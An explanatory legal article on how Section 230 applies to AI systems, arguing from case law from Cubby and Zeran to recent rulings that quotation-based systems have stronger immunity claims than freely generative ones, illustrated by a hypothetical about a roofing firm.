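# Why Section 230 favours AI systems that quote third-party content over systems that generate their own

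## What Section 230 says and which AI systems raise the question

Section 230 is a 1996 US federal law that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Under it, a person defamed by a stranger on a social network can usually sue the stranger but not the network. Congress wrote the law in the days of message boards, and courts later applied it to search engines and social media. Whether it also covers AI systems that answer questions depends largely on where the words in the answer come from.

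When a website falsely accuses a man of fraud, a search engine may quote the accusation word for word in its results, with a link to the site. A chatbot may produce the same accusation in reply to a question about another man, whom no website has accused. The damage to each man's reputation could be the same, but only the search company can point to someone else who provided the accusation.

Both situations have rough counterparts in real lawsuits described in the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, a man sued because one entry in Google's results for his name wrongly suggested that he had been involved in a case about indecency with a child. A federal appeals court held in 2016 that Section 230 barred the claim, even though Google's software had removed spaces and changed the font of the text it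 took from elsewhere. In June 2023 a radio host sued OpenAI over sentences that ChatGPT itself had generated, alleging that they defamed him.

### Two rulings from the 1990s

American defamation law had long treated publishers and distributors differently, as the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) explains. A newspaper that repeats a libel (a written defamatory statement) is liable as if it had made the statement first. A library or newsstand is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, of the defamatory material. When online services arrived, judges had to decide whether they were more like publishers or distributors.

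The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York gave the first answer in *Cubby, Inc. v. CompuServe Inc.* (1991). CompuServe, an early online service, offered subscribers a forum that carried Rumorville, a daily newsletter about broadcast journalism. According to the plaintiffs, Rumorville had called their competing database a "new start-up scam" and claimed that one of them had been "bounced" from an earlier job. A separate company managed the forum, and CompuServe had no opportunity to read the newsletter before its publisher uploaded it. The court treated CompuServe as a distributor and ruled in its favor because it neither knew nor had reason to know of the statements.

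Prodigy, a competitor, had marketed itself as a family-oriented network. It had content guidelines, software that screened posts for offensive language, and "Board Leaders" who could delete messages. Around 1994, an unidentified user of its "Money Talk" board accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of criminal fraud, and the firm sued Prodigy for $200 million. Prodigy objected that it could not manually review 60,000 messages a day. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), Justice Stuart Ain agreed with the *Cubby* court that bulletin boards should generally be treated like bookstores and libraries. But he held that Prodigy had become a publisher by making a "conscious choice" to gain the benefits of editorial control. He was not worried that other networks would stop moderating, because he expected the market to compensate them for the added control and legal exposure.

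The ruling held that Prodigy was a publisher but awarded no damages. The parties then settled, and the brokerage agreed not to oppose Prodigy's efforts to have the ruling overturned, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Representative Christopher Cox had already raised the case in the House on 4 August, comparing it with the CompuServe decision (Congressional Record, 1995). He said that CompuServe had escaped liability after letting everything through, while Prodigy faced stricter liability for trying to exercise some control, and told the House, "Mr. Chairman, that is backward." Cox and Representative Ron Wyden offered the amendment that became Section 230, and the negotiators who settled the final bill listed overruling *Stratton Oakmont* as one of the section's specific purposes.

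Courts soon read the law more broadly than that purpose required. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a man had told AOL about a hoax advertisement that included his telephone number, and he argued that, once notified, a service should at least be liable as a distributor. The appeals court ruled for AOL. Most other appeals courts adopted its reasoning, though the Congressional Research Service notes that some recent decisions signal a retreat. *Zeran* matters a great deal for a service that quotes, because under the older rule in *Cubby*, a complaint about a false passage could have been enough to end the protection.

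### The text and its three conditions

Under subsection (c)(1), the operative rule, no "provider or user of an interactive computer service" may "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information "provided by another information content provider". The section's heading in the U.S. Code, *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, reflects the dispute over Prodigy, but the text of (c)(1) does not make protection depend on whether a service moderates.

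The statute defines two of those phrases. An interactive computer service, under (f)(2), is "any information service, system, or access software provider" that gives multiple users access to a computer server. Courts have read this broadly to include Google, Facebook and Amazon, and even libraries and employers that provide computer access. An information content provider, under (f)(3), is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online. The words "in part" matter a good deal for AI, because a company that helped to develop a statement cannot escape responsibility merely because somebody else supplied the raw material. A company can hold both roles at once, so a newspaper's website may have protection for a reader's letter but not for the newspaper's own articles.

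A defendant that relies on (c)(1) therefore has to meet three conditions:

1. It provides or uses an interactive computer service.
2. The claim would treat it as the publisher or speaker of the information at issue.
3. Another information content provider provided that information.

If any of them fails, (c)(1) does not bar the claim. The highest court of Massachusetts applied the same three conditions in April 2026, when it let the state's suit over Instagram's design proceed against Meta. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims* (2026) explains that the court read the second condition narrowly. In the court's view, a claim treats a company as a publisher only when it seeks to hold the company liable for publishing a third party's content, and a complaint about addictive design features does not do that. Other courts read the condition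 more broadly.

When a chatbot defames someone, the first two conditions are usually met. An AI service that people reach over the internet almost certainly counts as an interactive computer service, although a model that runs entirely on a user's own device might not. A defamation suit against the service's operator treats the operator as a publisher or speaker almost by definition. That leaves the third condition, which courts usually test by asking whether the service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful.

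AI companies can point to one passage in the statute for support. The definition of an interactive computer service includes an "access software provider", which under (f)(4) covers anyone who provides tools that "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", or that search, reorganise or translate it. A summary of three web pages looks a lot like digested content. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, however, Justice Neil Gorsuch remarked that artificial intelligence now generates poetry and polemics, and that such content goes beyond picking, choosing, analysing or digesting. His remark was made during argument and binds no one. Digesting content also helps a company meet only the first condition, which is to qualify as an interactive computer service. A company that qualifies can still be the content provider of what its software produces.

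Subsection (c)(2) separately protects a service that restricts access to material it considers objectionable. Unlike (c)(1), it requires the service to act in good faith, but it is not limited to claims about other people's content.

Lawyers usually call the protection in (c)(1) "immunity", which is a little too strong in some places. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held in August 2026 that Section 230 is a defence to liability and does not give a company the right to avoid a lawsuit altogether. The protection also does not apply to some claims, including federal criminal charges and intellectual property suits.

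### How AI systems produce an answer

Developers train a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, on a vast collection of text, much of it from the internet. They adjust the program's internal numbers so that it better predicts which word plausibly follows the words before it. To answer a question, the program calculates how probable each possible next word is, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The selection usually involves some chance, so the same question can yield different answers. Developers also train the model on sample instructions and good responses, often written by paid contractors, which makes it far more likely to do what a user asks.

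The program does not have to look anything up during this process. It can reproduce passages that occur very often in the training text verbatim, but most of its output matches no single source. The output tends to be accurate for famous people and events because the training text repeats the same facts many times. For less famous ones, the most plausible continuation may be false. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) reports that version 3.5 of ChatGPT falsely stated that Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor and co-author of the paper, had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets. Lemley had written academic articles about trade secrets, which may explain the association. GPT-4, the newer model at the time, did not repeat the error.

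Researchers call such output a hallucination, meaning a statement by a model that is false or that its sources do not support. Hallucinations can be hard to spot because a model that imitates news reports may also invent quotations and attribute them to real newspapers. The company's legal problem is that nobody outside it wrote the accusation against Lemley. Free generation is text that a model composes from its training alone, without retrieving any documents. A company will find it hardest to name another information content provider for this kind of output.

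An extractive system instead searches a collection of existing documents, picks out the passages that bear on the question and displays them unchanged. Google's "featured snippets", which show a paragraph from a website above the ordinary results, are a familiar example. More complex versions chain several passages together. One research system, asked how many counties there are on the island where the novel with Daisy Buchanan is set, used a page on the character to find *The Great Gatsby*, a page on the novel to find Long Island, and a page on Long Island to extract the answer, "four".

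A system that only quotes third-party content cannot make up a sentence, but it can still mislead. Henderson and colleagues confirmed a 2021 case in which someone asked Google what to do about a seizure and got a medical website's list of things *not* to do, presented as the advice. Every word came from the website, but the excerpt left out the warning not to do these things. Google has since fixed the problem.

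Retrieval-augmented generation falls between these two designs. The system turns the user's question into a search, fetches documents, and adds their text to the model's input along with the question. The model then composes an answer as usual, one word at a time. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Google's Bard and ChatGPT with browsing all did this at times in 2023. The system can cite the documents, and having them in the input makes the answer much more likely to agree with them, but does not guarantee that it will. The model is still predicting plausible words, and it may merge two sources or add a detail that appears in neither.

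A grounded answer is based on identified third-party documents, whether it quotes or paraphrases them. Under Section 230, the difference between quoting and paraphrasing may matter as much as whether the answer has a source.

### The case for quotation

If the third condition decides most disputes, some designs have a better chance of immunity than others. A company whose system only quotes can name the author of every sentence, while a company whose system generates freely usually cannot. With retrieval-augmented generation, the company may be able to name an author for some sentences but not others. Henderson and colleagues argued in 2023 that Section 230 therefore favours AI systems that quote third-party content over systems that generate their own, which gives companies a legal reason to build systems that quote. They expected that confining a system to verbatim quotation would raise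 its chance of immunity and that basic generative models would often get none.

The claim that Section 230 favours AI systems that quote third-party content is an inference. The statute does not mention quotation or generation, and the decisions that most directly support the claim concern older services, such as the search results in *O'Kroley* and user reviews on Yelp. Lawyers have drawn other conclusions from the same materials. Jess Miers argued in 2023 that ChatGPT also runs entirely on third-party input, since it uses publicly available data to respond to users' prompts. On that view, a chatbot resembles a search engine, and quoting would give a company little extra protection. The law professor Eric Goldman has suggested that courts might treat the model and the user as co-creators, a status that, according to Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026), has no clear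 place under Section 230. Fortune (2025), by contrast, quoted a speaker who said the protection "almost certainly" does not extend to AI-generated content but conceded that no court had definitively settled the matter.

Miers's reading has a weak point in cases like Lemley's because (c)(1) protects only "information provided by another". Even if third parties supplied both the prompt and the training data, the accusation may appear in neither. Her argument is stronger where the model closely restates something a person wrote.

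The thesis also includes a claim about business. Even if courts give quotation more protection, a company may decide that customers want fluent answers and accept the legal risk of generating them. Justice Ain expected networks to make a similar choice when he ruled against Prodigy.

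## How courts decide who provided the content

Courts do not answer this question for a website as a whole. They look at the particular words or images that the plaintiff complains about, and a single page can contain some that Section 230 protects and some that it does not. Their reasoning usually comes down to three steps:

1. Identify exactly what makes the content unlawful. In a defamation case this is the false and damaging assertion. In a privacy case it may be the disclosure itself.
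2. Ask who supplied that element.
3. If someone else supplied it, ask whether the service nevertheless helped to make the content unlawful.

In *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008), the Ninth Circuit gave the example of a user who posts a message that a named person "did not steal the artwork". A website operator who corrects the spelling or trims the message for length keeps immunity, as long as the edits have nothing to do with the illegality. An operator who deletes the word "not" loses immunity because the deletion creates the accusation, even though the user wrote every remaining word.

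Courts decide whether a service provided the content by asking whether it materially contributed to the content's unlawfulness. They developed this test gradually, mostly in cases about message boards, dating profiles and housing listings.

### From message boards to material contribution

In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the court hardly needed a test for who provided the content, because AOL had only carried a hoax advertisement that someone else wrote. Under the ruling, a service does not become the author of a post by learning that it is false.

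In *Carafano v. Metrosplash* (2003), the website had written some of the words in the disputed profile. An unknown prankster had created a dating profile for the actress Christianne Carafano that gave her home address and suggested she wanted an unconventional liaison. She received threatening phone calls and sued the site. According to the Tenth Circuit's summary in *FTC v. Accusearch Inc* (2009), the prankster had written an essay and answered more than fifty questions from menus, each with four to nineteen options, some of them sexually suggestive. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the site, reasoning that no profile has any content until a user creates it.

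Five years later, in *Roommates.com*, the same court decided that this reasoning went too far. It heard the case en banc, with eleven judges instead of the usual three. The site had about 150,000 active listings and matched people who had spare rooms with people looking for one. To register, users had to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, then their preferences about housemates on the same points. Two fair housing groups sued, arguing that the site did online what housing law forbids a broker to do in person.

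The Ninth Circuit reached different results for different parts of the site. The company had no immunity for the registration questions because it had written them. Users chose the answers, but the company required them to pick from a fixed set of options, which made it a co-developer of the preferences on each profile. Its search and email system had no protection either, because it used those answers to hide listings. A gay man, for instance, would receive no email about a room whose owner had ruled out gay men. The company kept its immunity for "Additional Comments", a blank text box, because it published whatever users wrote there and had not asked for the demands some of them made about a housemate's race or religion.

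Under Chief Judge Alex Kozinski's test, a website develops unlawful content by "materially contributing to its alleged unlawfulness". The test interprets the words "creation or development" in the statute's definition of an information content provider. He reasoned that if developing content meant adding to it in any way, every search engine would be a content provider, which would eliminate the immunity. Limiting the word to originating content would make "development" redundant with "creation", so he chose a meaning between the two.

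The definition also contains the words "in whole or in part", so a single item can have two providers. Nobody in *Roommates.com* disputed that the users had provided their own profiles, but Kozinski wrote that the company had provided them too. A projectionist may press the last button before a film appears, he explained, but that does not make him its sole producer. The Tenth Circuit agreed a year later that several content providers may share responsibility for one piece of information.

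Kozinski still thought *Carafano* was rightly decided, but for a new reason. Both sites used menus, but nothing in the dating site's menus encouraged anyone to lie, and Carafano's complaint was about lies about her in the profile. The housing site's menus required users to state the discriminatory preferences that the housing groups complained about. The dating site had supplied neutral tools, meaning features that work the same way for lawful and unlawful content. An ordinary search engine is another example, even when somebody types in "white roommate".

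Judge Margaret McKeown, who dissented in part with two colleagues, objected that the majority had confused immunity with liability. No court had yet found that the site broke housing law, but the majority had to assume something about what was illegal in order to decide what counted as contributing to it. She also feared for any service that sorts or searches what users provide. Her first point describes the test accurately. A housing site can lose immunity for a menu that asks for race, while a dating site can keep its immunity with the same menu, so a company cannot assess a feature without knowing which claim it will face. As a concession, the majority said that close cases should be resolved in favour of immunity, so that websites would not face "death by ten thousand duck-bites".

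### Exact copies and added comments

A company can lose its immunity without changing what its source provided. From 2003 to 2006, Accusearch advertised personal telephone records on its website, Abika.com. Customers paid for an order, outside researchers obtained the records, and Accusearch passed them on. With a few exceptions, federal law bars telephone companies from disclosing such records without the subscriber's consent. The Federal Trade Commission sued, and Accusearch replied that all the information had come from the researchers and the telephone companies.

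The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that defence in 2009. The offending content was the confidential information itself, so the records did not need to be false or even altered. Judge Harris Hartz traced "develop" to an Old French word for unwrapping and concluded that Accusearch had developed the records by exposing them to public view. To keep this broad meaning from defeating the immunity, he read "responsible" narrowly, so that a service answers for such material only when it "specifically encourages development of what is offensive" about it. He compared this to a highway builder, who is not responsible for a bank robber who escapes on the road. Accusearch met the test because it had asked for confidential records and paid people to get them, knowing that they were using fraud or other illegal means. The court upheld an order requiring it to give up $199,692.71 in profits.

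Accusearch had relied on an earlier case, *Ben Ezra, Weinstein & Co. v. America Online* (2000), in which AOL bought share prices from a vendor and some of them were wrong. Like Accusearch, AOL had solicited the information, but it kept its immunity. Hartz explained that AOL had asked for share prices, not errors, and had emailed the vendor to request corrections. A service that seeks accurate material can therefore keep its immunity when some of it is false, but the same argument fails if the material is unlawful to publish at all.

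Judge Timothy Tymkovich agreed with the result but called the majority's reading of the definition "an unnecessary extension". He would have ruled against Accusearch because the Commission's case was about the company's conduct, regardless of what its website published. In his blog post *Roommates.com Infects the Tenth Circuit*, Eric Goldman also worried that the majority's loose language could considerably narrow Section 230 immunity, though he conceded that a seller of illicit records had always been a borderline case for it.

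Anyone who republishes private material can also lose immunity. In *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), a newsletter editor distributed a tipster's email that falsely alleged some artwork was stolen. The Ninth Circuit later explained that the editor's small corrections did not remove his immunity. But if he had not believed that the tipster sent the email for publication online, he counted as a developer because the decision to publish was his own. This problem arises less often with text on a public web page than with a leaked letter.

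*Jones v. Dirty World Entm't Recordings* (2014) tested how far a publisher may go in choosing and commenting on other people's statements. Nik Richie ran a gossip site called The Dirty. Anonymous users uploaded material, and Richie selected what to publish and added his own remarks, according to the Sixth Circuit's opinion. Several posts made sexual allegations about Sarah Jones, a high school teacher and cheerleader for the Cincinnati Bengals. She asked Richie to remove one and he refused. Under another he wrote, "Why are all high school teachers freaks in the sack?" A jury awarded her $38,000 in compensation and $300,000 in punitive damages, according to Justia's summary.

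The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, threw out the verdict. It adopted the material contribution test and found the trial court's definition of "development" too broad, as internetcases' *Sixth Circuit holds thedirty.com entitled to Section 230 immunity* reports. Under that test, a site loses immunity only if it is responsible for what makes the content unlawful, and Richie had only displayed the allegations. The court also rejected the idea that his remarks endorsed the posts and so made them his own. Techdirt's *Phew* (2014) quotes its view that an "adoption or ratification theory" abuses "the concept of responsibility". Richie would have had no immunity for his own defamatory statements, but Jones had based her claims on what the anonymous users wrote.

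### Search snippets, star ratings and map pins

The Dirty showed posts more or less as their authors wrote them. Search engines and review sites use software to cut material, add it up or convert it into another form before showing it. Companies that defend AI systems have the most to gain from the cases about this kind of automated reuse.

*O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016) concerned how Google cut third-party text for a search snippet. Colin O'Kroley searched for his own name and found the words "indecency with a child in Trial Court Cause N . . . Colin O'Kroley v Pringle". According to Justia's summary of the case, a service that summarised judicial opinions had listed his lawsuit directly after an indecency case. Google's snippet joined a phrase from one entry to the title of the next, although anyone who followed the link could see that the two cases were unrelated. O'Kroley demanded $19.2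 trillion, on theories ranging from libel to cruel and unusual punishment.

Google won in the Sixth Circuit because Judge Jeffrey Sutton treated its changes to spacing and font as traditional editorial functions, even though they were automatic, according to the ABA Journal's *$19 trillion suit over Google search result is tossed by 6th Circuit*. A federal court in New Jersey had already applied Section 230 to search snippets in *Obado v. Magedson* (2014).

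However, the harm to O'Kroley came from the cut, not from the changes to spaces and fonts. The cut created a damaging suggestion that appeared nowhere in the source, which makes the snippet look like the message with the missing "not". The two can be distinguished because the summary service had itself put the two entries side by side, the dots showed that something was missing, and Google's software had no special rule for O'Kroley. But the court discussed Google's liability only briefly, as Goldman's blog post *Search Engine Snippets Protected By Section 230* notes. *O'Kroley* is good authority for automatic excerpting in general but weaker authority for an excerpt that creates a false meaning.

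Yelp's software calculates star ratings that no single reviewer wrote. In *Kimzey v. Yelp* (2016), the Ninth Circuit nevertheless held that these ratings were user-generated data, because Yelp had merely used a neutral tool to reduce customers' voluntary scores to a single number between one and five. The D.C. Circuit quoted this reasoning in *Marshall's Locksmith Service Inc. v. Google, LLC* (2019) and extended it to maps.

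Fourteen locksmith companies sued Google, Microsoft and Yahoo over competitors they called scam locksmiths. These competitors allegedly published hundreds or thousands of websites with false or missing addresses, so that people locked out of their homes would think a locksmith was nearby. The search engines turned the information into pins on a map. The plaintiffs claimed the search engines did this knowingly, so that honest locksmiths would have to buy advertisements to be seen.

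Chief Judge Merrick Garland concluded that the search companies were immune for republishing the scam websites, even if they knew the content was fraudulent. The plaintiffs' lawyer had more or less conceded this point. Garland then compared map pins based on an exact street address with the dot that shows a phone's position on a map. The phone supplies the location data, and the search engine only chooses how to display it. He wrote that if changing the format ended the immunity, nothing would be immune, because a search engine must always translate a digital signal into text or pictures. The plaintiffs suggested protecting only the pins for honest locksmiths, but Garland refused because Congress had also immunised the republication of false information.

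Vague addresses were harder. A scam website might say only that the business served the Washington metropolitan area and list a number with the local 202 area code. The plaintiffs said that the search engine would then put the pin at an arbitrary point in that area. Such a pin is more specific than its source, because no one had given Google that exact location. The D.C. Circuit still found the pins immune because third-party information limited where they could go, and a neutral algorithm chose the spot without distinguishing between honest and dishonest businesses. The plaintiffs had weakened their case on the second point by alleging that the scammers "tricked Google".

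The result also makes sense under the three steps. The listings were misleading because they claimed that a distant business was local, and the scammers had supplied that claim. The software only added false precision to it.

Garland set two limits. First, he warned in a footnote that Section 230 does not necessarily protect all information that a company derives from third parties. The court did not have to decide when deriving information becomes creating it, because these pins stayed close to their sources and came from a neutral process. Second, he rejected the suggestion, made by the companies' lawyer at the hearing, that they would be immune even if they entirely fabricated a locksmith's address. Garland called this "remarkable" and reasoned that nobody else would have provided a fabricated address.

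Two of the plaintiffs' allegations might have shown where the line falls between those limits, but the court ruled on neither. The plaintiffs claimed that the companies altered some results by hand to increase profits, but they dropped this argument on appeal. They also claimed that the software moved a scammer's pin to suit the searcher's location, but they had left that out of their complaint. The court therefore left open how closely derived information must follow its source. This is the question that matters most for AI, and Henderson and colleagues tie their own analysis to the technical details of each system.

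### Courts that look for "shaping"

Some recent decisions describe the test more loosely. LiveRamp, a data broker, allegedly gathered names, addresses, browsing histories and other details from many sources and combined them into profiles of 700 million people. Its marketplace offered access to groups such as people with cancer and union members. Two women sued for invasion of privacy, and LiveRamp asked the court to dismiss the suit at an early stage, on the ground that the complaint, even if true, stated no valid claim. In July 2025, in *Riganian v. LiveRamp Holdings, Inc.*, a federal trial judge in the Northern District of California refused to apply Section 230 to the claims about the marketplace.

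The judge cited *Roommates.com* for the rule that immunity does not apply when a defendant "contributes to or shapes the content at issue". But on the pages he cited, Kozinski wrote that merely augmenting content is not enough and that the defendant must contribute to its unlawfulness. The judge's wording omits that requirement. Goldman, who has complained about the phrase before, calls the shaping exception "nonsensical and illogical" in his blog post *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*. An editor who trims a letter shapes it, and so does software that cuts a snippet or averages a set of reviews, so the phrase, read literally, would remove protection that appeals courts have granted for years.

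LiveRamp would probably have lost under the stricter test too. The plaintiffs argued that combining large amounts of data can violate privacy even when each item is harmless on its own, and LiveRamp did the combining. In *Kimzey*, by contrast, a bad rating hurts a business because customers gave it low scores, not because Yelp averaged them. The judge also found that the plaintiffs were not treating LiveRamp as a publisher of other people's content, so the defence failed on a second condition. He was ruling on allegations that have not yet been proved. The ruling's effect on other services will depend on whether other judges follow its result or reuse the phrase.

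In *Chabot v. Frazier* (July 2025), a Texas appeals court held that a defendant who had copied two news articles exactly had not established immunity on the limited record before it. A state representative had sued Chabot for republishing the articles, one of which had a headline saying that the representative had been dishonourably discharged from the police. He said that Chabot had known of inaccuracies in that article and that the broadcaster had already published a corrected version. The court described Section 230 as protecting those who "merely passively" permit publication, and added in a footnote that a defendant who shapes content has no immunity. Goldman replied that publishing is never passive and that courts have protected word-for-word republication before. The decision is also hard to reconcile with *Zeran*, under which notice of an error does not end the protection. If other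 courts followed *Chabot*, a service that quoted an outdated version of a corrected article could not count on immunity.

Someone who adds a comment to copied text can lose immunity for the post. In October 2025 a federal court in Missouri let a suit proceed against Richard Brattin, a state senator who had reposted a false claim that an illegal immigrant was behind a shooting at a parade. The post included a photograph of a man who had no connection to the shooting. Brattin had added only a call for the president to close the border. The court denied him immunity because the suit targeted his own post. Goldman agreed that Section 230 did not cover the added words, but pointed out that they contained nothing false about the man in the photograph. The Sixth Circuit had treated Richie's remarks separately from the accusations above them, but the Missouri court did not separate Brattin's comment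 from the claim he reposted.

Courts have also become more willing to find encouragement. EZ Lynk runs a system through which drivers install software on their vehicles, including "delete tunes" that defeat emissions controls. A trial court had given the company immunity, but the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, disagreed in August 2025. The government alleged that EZ Lynk had worked with makers of delete tunes before launching its product, and that one of them helped to run its Facebook group. The judges thought this suggested that the company had recruited the makers and specifically encouraged what was unlawful about their software, which is the *Accusearch* standard. Goldman objects that every app store works with developers to make their apps compatible. The allegations were narrower, since these partners made the tools at issue, but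 a plaintiff could describe much ordinary technical cooperation in similar terms. In March 2026 another court denied Meta immunity in *Bouck* because Meta's generative AI had allegedly contributed to advertising copy, as Goldman's blog post *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) reports.

Some courts still use the older approach. In September 2025 a federal court in California considered state-law claims against Teleflora, which provides online shops for independent florists. The court found that the plaintiffs had shown at most that Teleflora controlled, supervised, monitored and profited from the offending content. This was not enough, because Teleflora had not created or developed any of it. The following month an Illinois judge ruled for Google in a man's suit over the articles that appeared when people searched for his name. The judge observed that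 Google had not written the articles.

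## How protection changes from quotation to free generation

Henderson and colleagues expected Section 230 to protect quotation most strongly because courts had already protected similar search features. But their category of extractive systems ranges from those that show a short search snippet to those that assemble a whole paragraph from other people's sentences. These designs carry different risks, so the comparison below treats them separately.

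An invented example makes the differences easier to see. A homeowner asks an AI system whether anyone has sued Alder Roofing. Nobody has, but the answer leaves her believing that the state attorney general sued the firm for taking deposits on roofs it never built. She hires someone else, and Alder wants to sue the system's operator. The error could have started in either of two ways:

- A blogger falsely accused Alder, and the system repeated the accusation.
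- A newspaper accurately reported a lawsuit against another firm, Baxter Roofing, and the system transferred the accusation to Alder. The article includes the sentence "The attorney general sued the company in March". It also mentions Alder further down as a competitor, so a search for Alder finds it.

The table gives a rough estimate of the operator's claim to immunity, inferred from the older cases and from Henderson and colleagues' analysis.

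| Design | Closest precedent | The blogger lied about Alder | The newspaper wrote about Baxter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link with snippet | *O'Kroley* | Very strong | Fairly strong |
| Single quoted passage | *O'Kroley*, or the deleted "not" in *Roommates.com* | Strong | Doubtful |
| Several quotations joined | The deleted "not" in *Roommates.com* | Strong | Weak |
| Paraphrase with citations | The map pins in *Marshall's Locksmith* | Reasonable but disputed | Very weak |
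| Free generation | None that is close | Weak, unless the output closely repeats the blogger | Almost none |

### Links with snippets

A search engine finds the web pages in its index that match the homeowner's words, ranks them and shows a few lines from each beneath its link. The courts in *O'Kroley* and *Obado* both protected search engines that did this. If the blogger invented the lawsuit, the blogger provided the accusation, and under *Zeran* the search engine's operator keeps its immunity even after Alder complains.

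Perault (2023), who thinks Section 230 does not cover chatbots, allowed in *Section 230 Won't Protect ChatGPT* that a court might protect a language model that only ranks search results or highlights text in them. Protection depends on what the software does with the text, so a search engine does not lose it merely because it contains AI. Ryan (2024), in *Generative AI Will Break the Internet*, finds support for this view in *Force v. Facebook* (2019), a suit that blamed Facebook's algorithms for promoting content from Hamas. The Second Circuit ruled for Facebook because the algorithms matched posts to users by objective factors and left the posts "materially unaltered".

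If the newspaper wrote about Baxter, the snippet might read "The attorney general sued the company in March . . . Alder Roofing". Google won *O'Kroley*, a case about a snippet with a very similar cut. As in that case, both halves come from one page, the dots show that text is missing, and the homeowner can follow the link to read it.

In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the family of a child who died attempting a "Blackout Challenge" sued over videos that TikTok's algorithm had recommended to her. The Third Circuit held that the recommendations were TikTok's own speech. Gray and Block's *Beyond the Search Bar* says this reasoning extends easily to AI search engines. If it does, it would seem to cover a plain list of links too, since every search engine chooses and orders its results. A court could still distinguish search from TikTok's recommendations, because TikTok selected videos using data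 about the child's interests, while a search engine returns pages that match a question the user typed.

### A single quoted passage

A featured snippet goes further by presenting one passage as the answer to the question. If the passage contains the blogger's lie, the operator's legal position hardly changes, because the blogger still wrote the accusation. In Nolan (2025), *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation*, Fordham law professor Chinmayi Sharma said that immunity often survives when AI pulls quotes or snippets as a search engine does.

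The newspaper's article is a harder case. The system answers a question about Alder by displaying the sentence "The attorney general sued the company in March". A reporter wrote that sentence, and it is true in the article, where "the company" means Baxter. But on the results page it appears to mean Alder.

Google's answer about seizures shows how much harm a change in meaning could do. It presented a medical website's list of things *not* to do as advice. Henderson and colleagues thought courts might be less inclined to grant immunity in such a case, because any liability would result from the excerpt changing the original page's meaning. An injured person could hardly sue the website, which had given the right advice.

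The closest comparison is Judge Kozinski's example of a website operator who deletes the word "not" from a user's message and is responsible for the resulting accusation despite adding nothing. Google could object that Kozinski had a deliberate edit in mind, while its software treats every page alike. The D.C. Circuit found a similar point persuasive when it protected map pins that an algorithm had placed more or less arbitrarily. But in that case scam locksmiths had supplied the misleading claim that they were local, whereas neither the medical website nor the newspaper that wrote about Baxter supplied anything misleading.

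*Roommates.com* therefore seems the better guide, although the operator could cite *O'Kroley* in its defence. The operator could also avoid much of the problem by showing the newspaper's headline, which names Baxter, above the sentence. Few readers would then think the sentence was about Alder.

### Several quotations joined together

More complex extractive systems break a question into parts, find a passage for each and print the passages in sequence. If a user asks about Alder, such a system might quote "Alder Roofing has served the county since 1998" from the firm's own website, followed by "The attorney general sued the company in March" from the newspaper. Someone reading the two sentences together would think the attorney general had sued Alder. Neither author made that accusation or put the sentences side by side.

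Henderson and colleagues argue that Section 230 still protects a quotation, but does not protect a false or defamatory context that the system adds to it, if the harm comes from that context. They cite *Roommates.com*, where the court likewise separated what users wrote from what the site had built around it.

If the blogger lied, this division helps the operator, because the whole accusation is in the blogger's sentence and a harmless sentence about Alder's history does not make it worse. The operator would run a greater risk if its software added linking words of its own. A phrase such as "for this reason, customers should avoid the firm" would be the operator's contribution, even if it appeared between two exact quotations.

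If the newspaper wrote about Baxter, the operator is in a worse position than Google was in *O'Kroley*, because there the source had already put the two entries side by side. Here the operator's software combined sentences from two unrelated websites. The problem resembles that in *Riganian v. LiveRamp*, where the plaintiffs complained that a data broker had combined items that might have been harmless separately. An operator can therefore have a weak claim to immunity even if its system copies every sentence exactly.

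### A paraphrase with citations

Google's AI Overviews, the short answers that appear above many search results, use retrieval-augmented generation and link to their sources. The homeowner might read that Alder Roofing "faces a state lawsuit over unfinished work", with a link beside the sentence.

If the link leads to the blogger's false post, the operator can argue that the blogger provided the information even though the model chose the words. Section 230 refers to "information", and Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that opposes immunity for language models, accepts that the law does not require a service to present third-party content in full or verbatim. Courts have also let services change the form of what they receive, as Yelp does when it turns reviews into star ratings. Under the material contribution test, protection depends on who made the content unlawful, and a faithful paraphrase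 of a false accusation adds no new falsehood.

A homeowner who read an accusation on a blog and repeated it in her own post, in different words, would be the author of that post and probably responsible for it. Public Knowledge applies this reasoning to language models, arguing that a speaker cannot escape blame by saying "I learned it on YouTube". Gray and Block compare AI search engines to a researcher who surveys existing studies. Other people wrote the studies, but the survey is the researcher's own work. They conclude that AI search engines materially contribute to the answers they produce.

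Their comparison shows that the wording is new, but *Roommates.com* also requires that the wording contribute to the illegality. Even so, Perault found it hard to imagine a court deciding that a model that summarizes search results does not develop the summary at least in part. An operator that paraphrases the blogger faithfully has a reasonable argument for immunity, but it has to win a dispute that an operator quoting the blogger can mostly avoid.

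Small changes make the argument weaker. If the blogger wrote that "a former customer says" Alder faces a lawsuit and the paraphrase states it as fact, part of the harm comes from the missing attribution. A summary can also omit the signs that its source is a joke. In May 2024, AI Overviews showed users advice to eat at least one small rock a day. Gray and Block traced the advice to an article in the satirical newspaper The Onion. A software company, ResFrac, had reposted the article because its picture showed one of the company's advisers. The original recommended hiding rocks in peanut butter or ice cream and allowed for a five-pound cobblestone, so its readers could tell it was a joke. As with the seizure list, the source supplied the words or ideas but not the harmful message.

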